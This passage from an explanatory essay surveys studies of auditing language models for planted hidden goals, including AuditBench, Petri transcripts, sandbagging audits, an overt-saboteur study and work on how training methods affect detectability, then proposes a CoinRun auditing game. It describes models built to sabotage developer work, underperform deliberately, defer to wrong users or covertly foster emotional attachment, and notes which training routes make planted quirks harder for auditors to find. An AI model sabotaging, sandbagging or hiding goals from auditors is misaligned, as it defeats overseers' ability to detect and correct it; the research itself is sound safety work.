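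Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it repeatedly. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents again succeeded mainly by searching the training data and reading the model's internals. The researchers also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

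*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) broadened the test to 56 language models with 14 planted behaviours. Some resemble goals, such as secretly trying to make users emotionally attached, while others are closer to habits, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best extra tool, a helper model that writes varied openings for the target model to continue.

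Petri was the tool most like a learned simulator, in that a model invents both the scene and the tool replies. Investigators who could read Petri's transcripts succeeded in only 30.9% of runs. They caught models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the transcripts, but they caught a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. In runs where investigators read Petri's summaries, they questioned the target about a third as often as those who could only chat, and in half of those runs they used the questions to test ideas from Petri. Petri's default scenarios were used, and they did not suit many of the planted behaviours, so better ones might have helped. Even so, simulated episodes can distract an auditor from simpler tests.

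AuditBench allows ten guesses and counts a run as a success if any of them is right, so it doesn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included harmless models among the five that auditors checked for deliberate underperformance on tests. The three harmless models had odd but irrelevant habits, such as switching languages. In the first phase, the auditors flagged all three and classified one of the five models correctly. In the second, when they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. One team's results aren't enough to estimate an error rate, but they show that auditors can easily mistake strange behaviour for a sign of a hidden motive.

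*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports a better result in an easier auditing game. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who read the most suspicious ones identified all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Petri had usually flagged sabotage in the individual transcripts of the other two, but these cases were lost among the other transcripts. An auditor who runs thousands of simulated episodes should therefore read the most extreme transcripts as well as checking the average scores.

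### Why planted goals may be easier to find

Developers usually plant a goal by briefly training a model on that goal alone. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that this leaves traces in the model's activations, even on unrelated text. An AI investigator could use these traces to identify the purpose of the training in 33 models. Ordinary training covers many purposes at once and would probably leave much weaker traces.

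In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used different training methods to plant the same quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each version of a quirk appeared about equally often. The versions still varied widely in how easily tools could detect them. Mixing the relevant examples into a model's normal training, which is more realistic, often made the quirk harder to find than training on them afterwards. Quirks were also harder to find in models that had picked them up by imitating another model's answers. A tool that answers questions about a model's activations identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models.

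Planting a goal can also make an audit harder by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method, and the models recovered much of their lost ability to hold a conversation. One tool for reading activations tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. When an auditor fails to find a planted goal, the failure may therefore be partly due to how the developers planted it.

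These studies mostly concern tools that read activations. Planted goals may also be easier to find from behaviour, because developers usually choose goals that they can describe in a sentence and that show up reliably. The maze agent's goal would be harder to describe and detect, because the agent sometimes preferred the cheese and sometimes the corner.

### A test for learned simulators

Nobody appears to have run a game like this with a learned simulator, but CoinRun would suit one. The organizers could reward some agents for reaching the coin wherever it is and others for reaching the right-hand wall. They could train a third group on the original levels, so that any wrong goal would develop by accident. A few decoys could seek the coin but have trouble seeing it when it isn't near the wall. All the agents would have to play the original levels equally well.

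The auditors would receive recordings of those levels and be able to run the agents, but would not have the game's code. They would train a simulator, give a probability for each possible goal, and predict what each agent would do in a set of hidden levels. The organizers would then check the predictions by running the agents on the hidden levels in the real game. A second group of auditors would get only the recordings, to show how much the simulator helps. A third group could edit the real levels, to show how much the simulator's errors reduce the auditors' accuracy.

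The hidden levels matter most for the agents trained on the original levels, because nobody knows for certain what goals those agents have. The organizers can still check whether the auditors predicted these agents' behaviour correctly, and whether those predictions were as accurate as the ones for the agents with planted goals.

The game would need many harmless agents to measure the rate of false accusations. If the auditors examined 20 coin-seekers and accused none of them of having another goal, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 coin-seekers with no false accusations.
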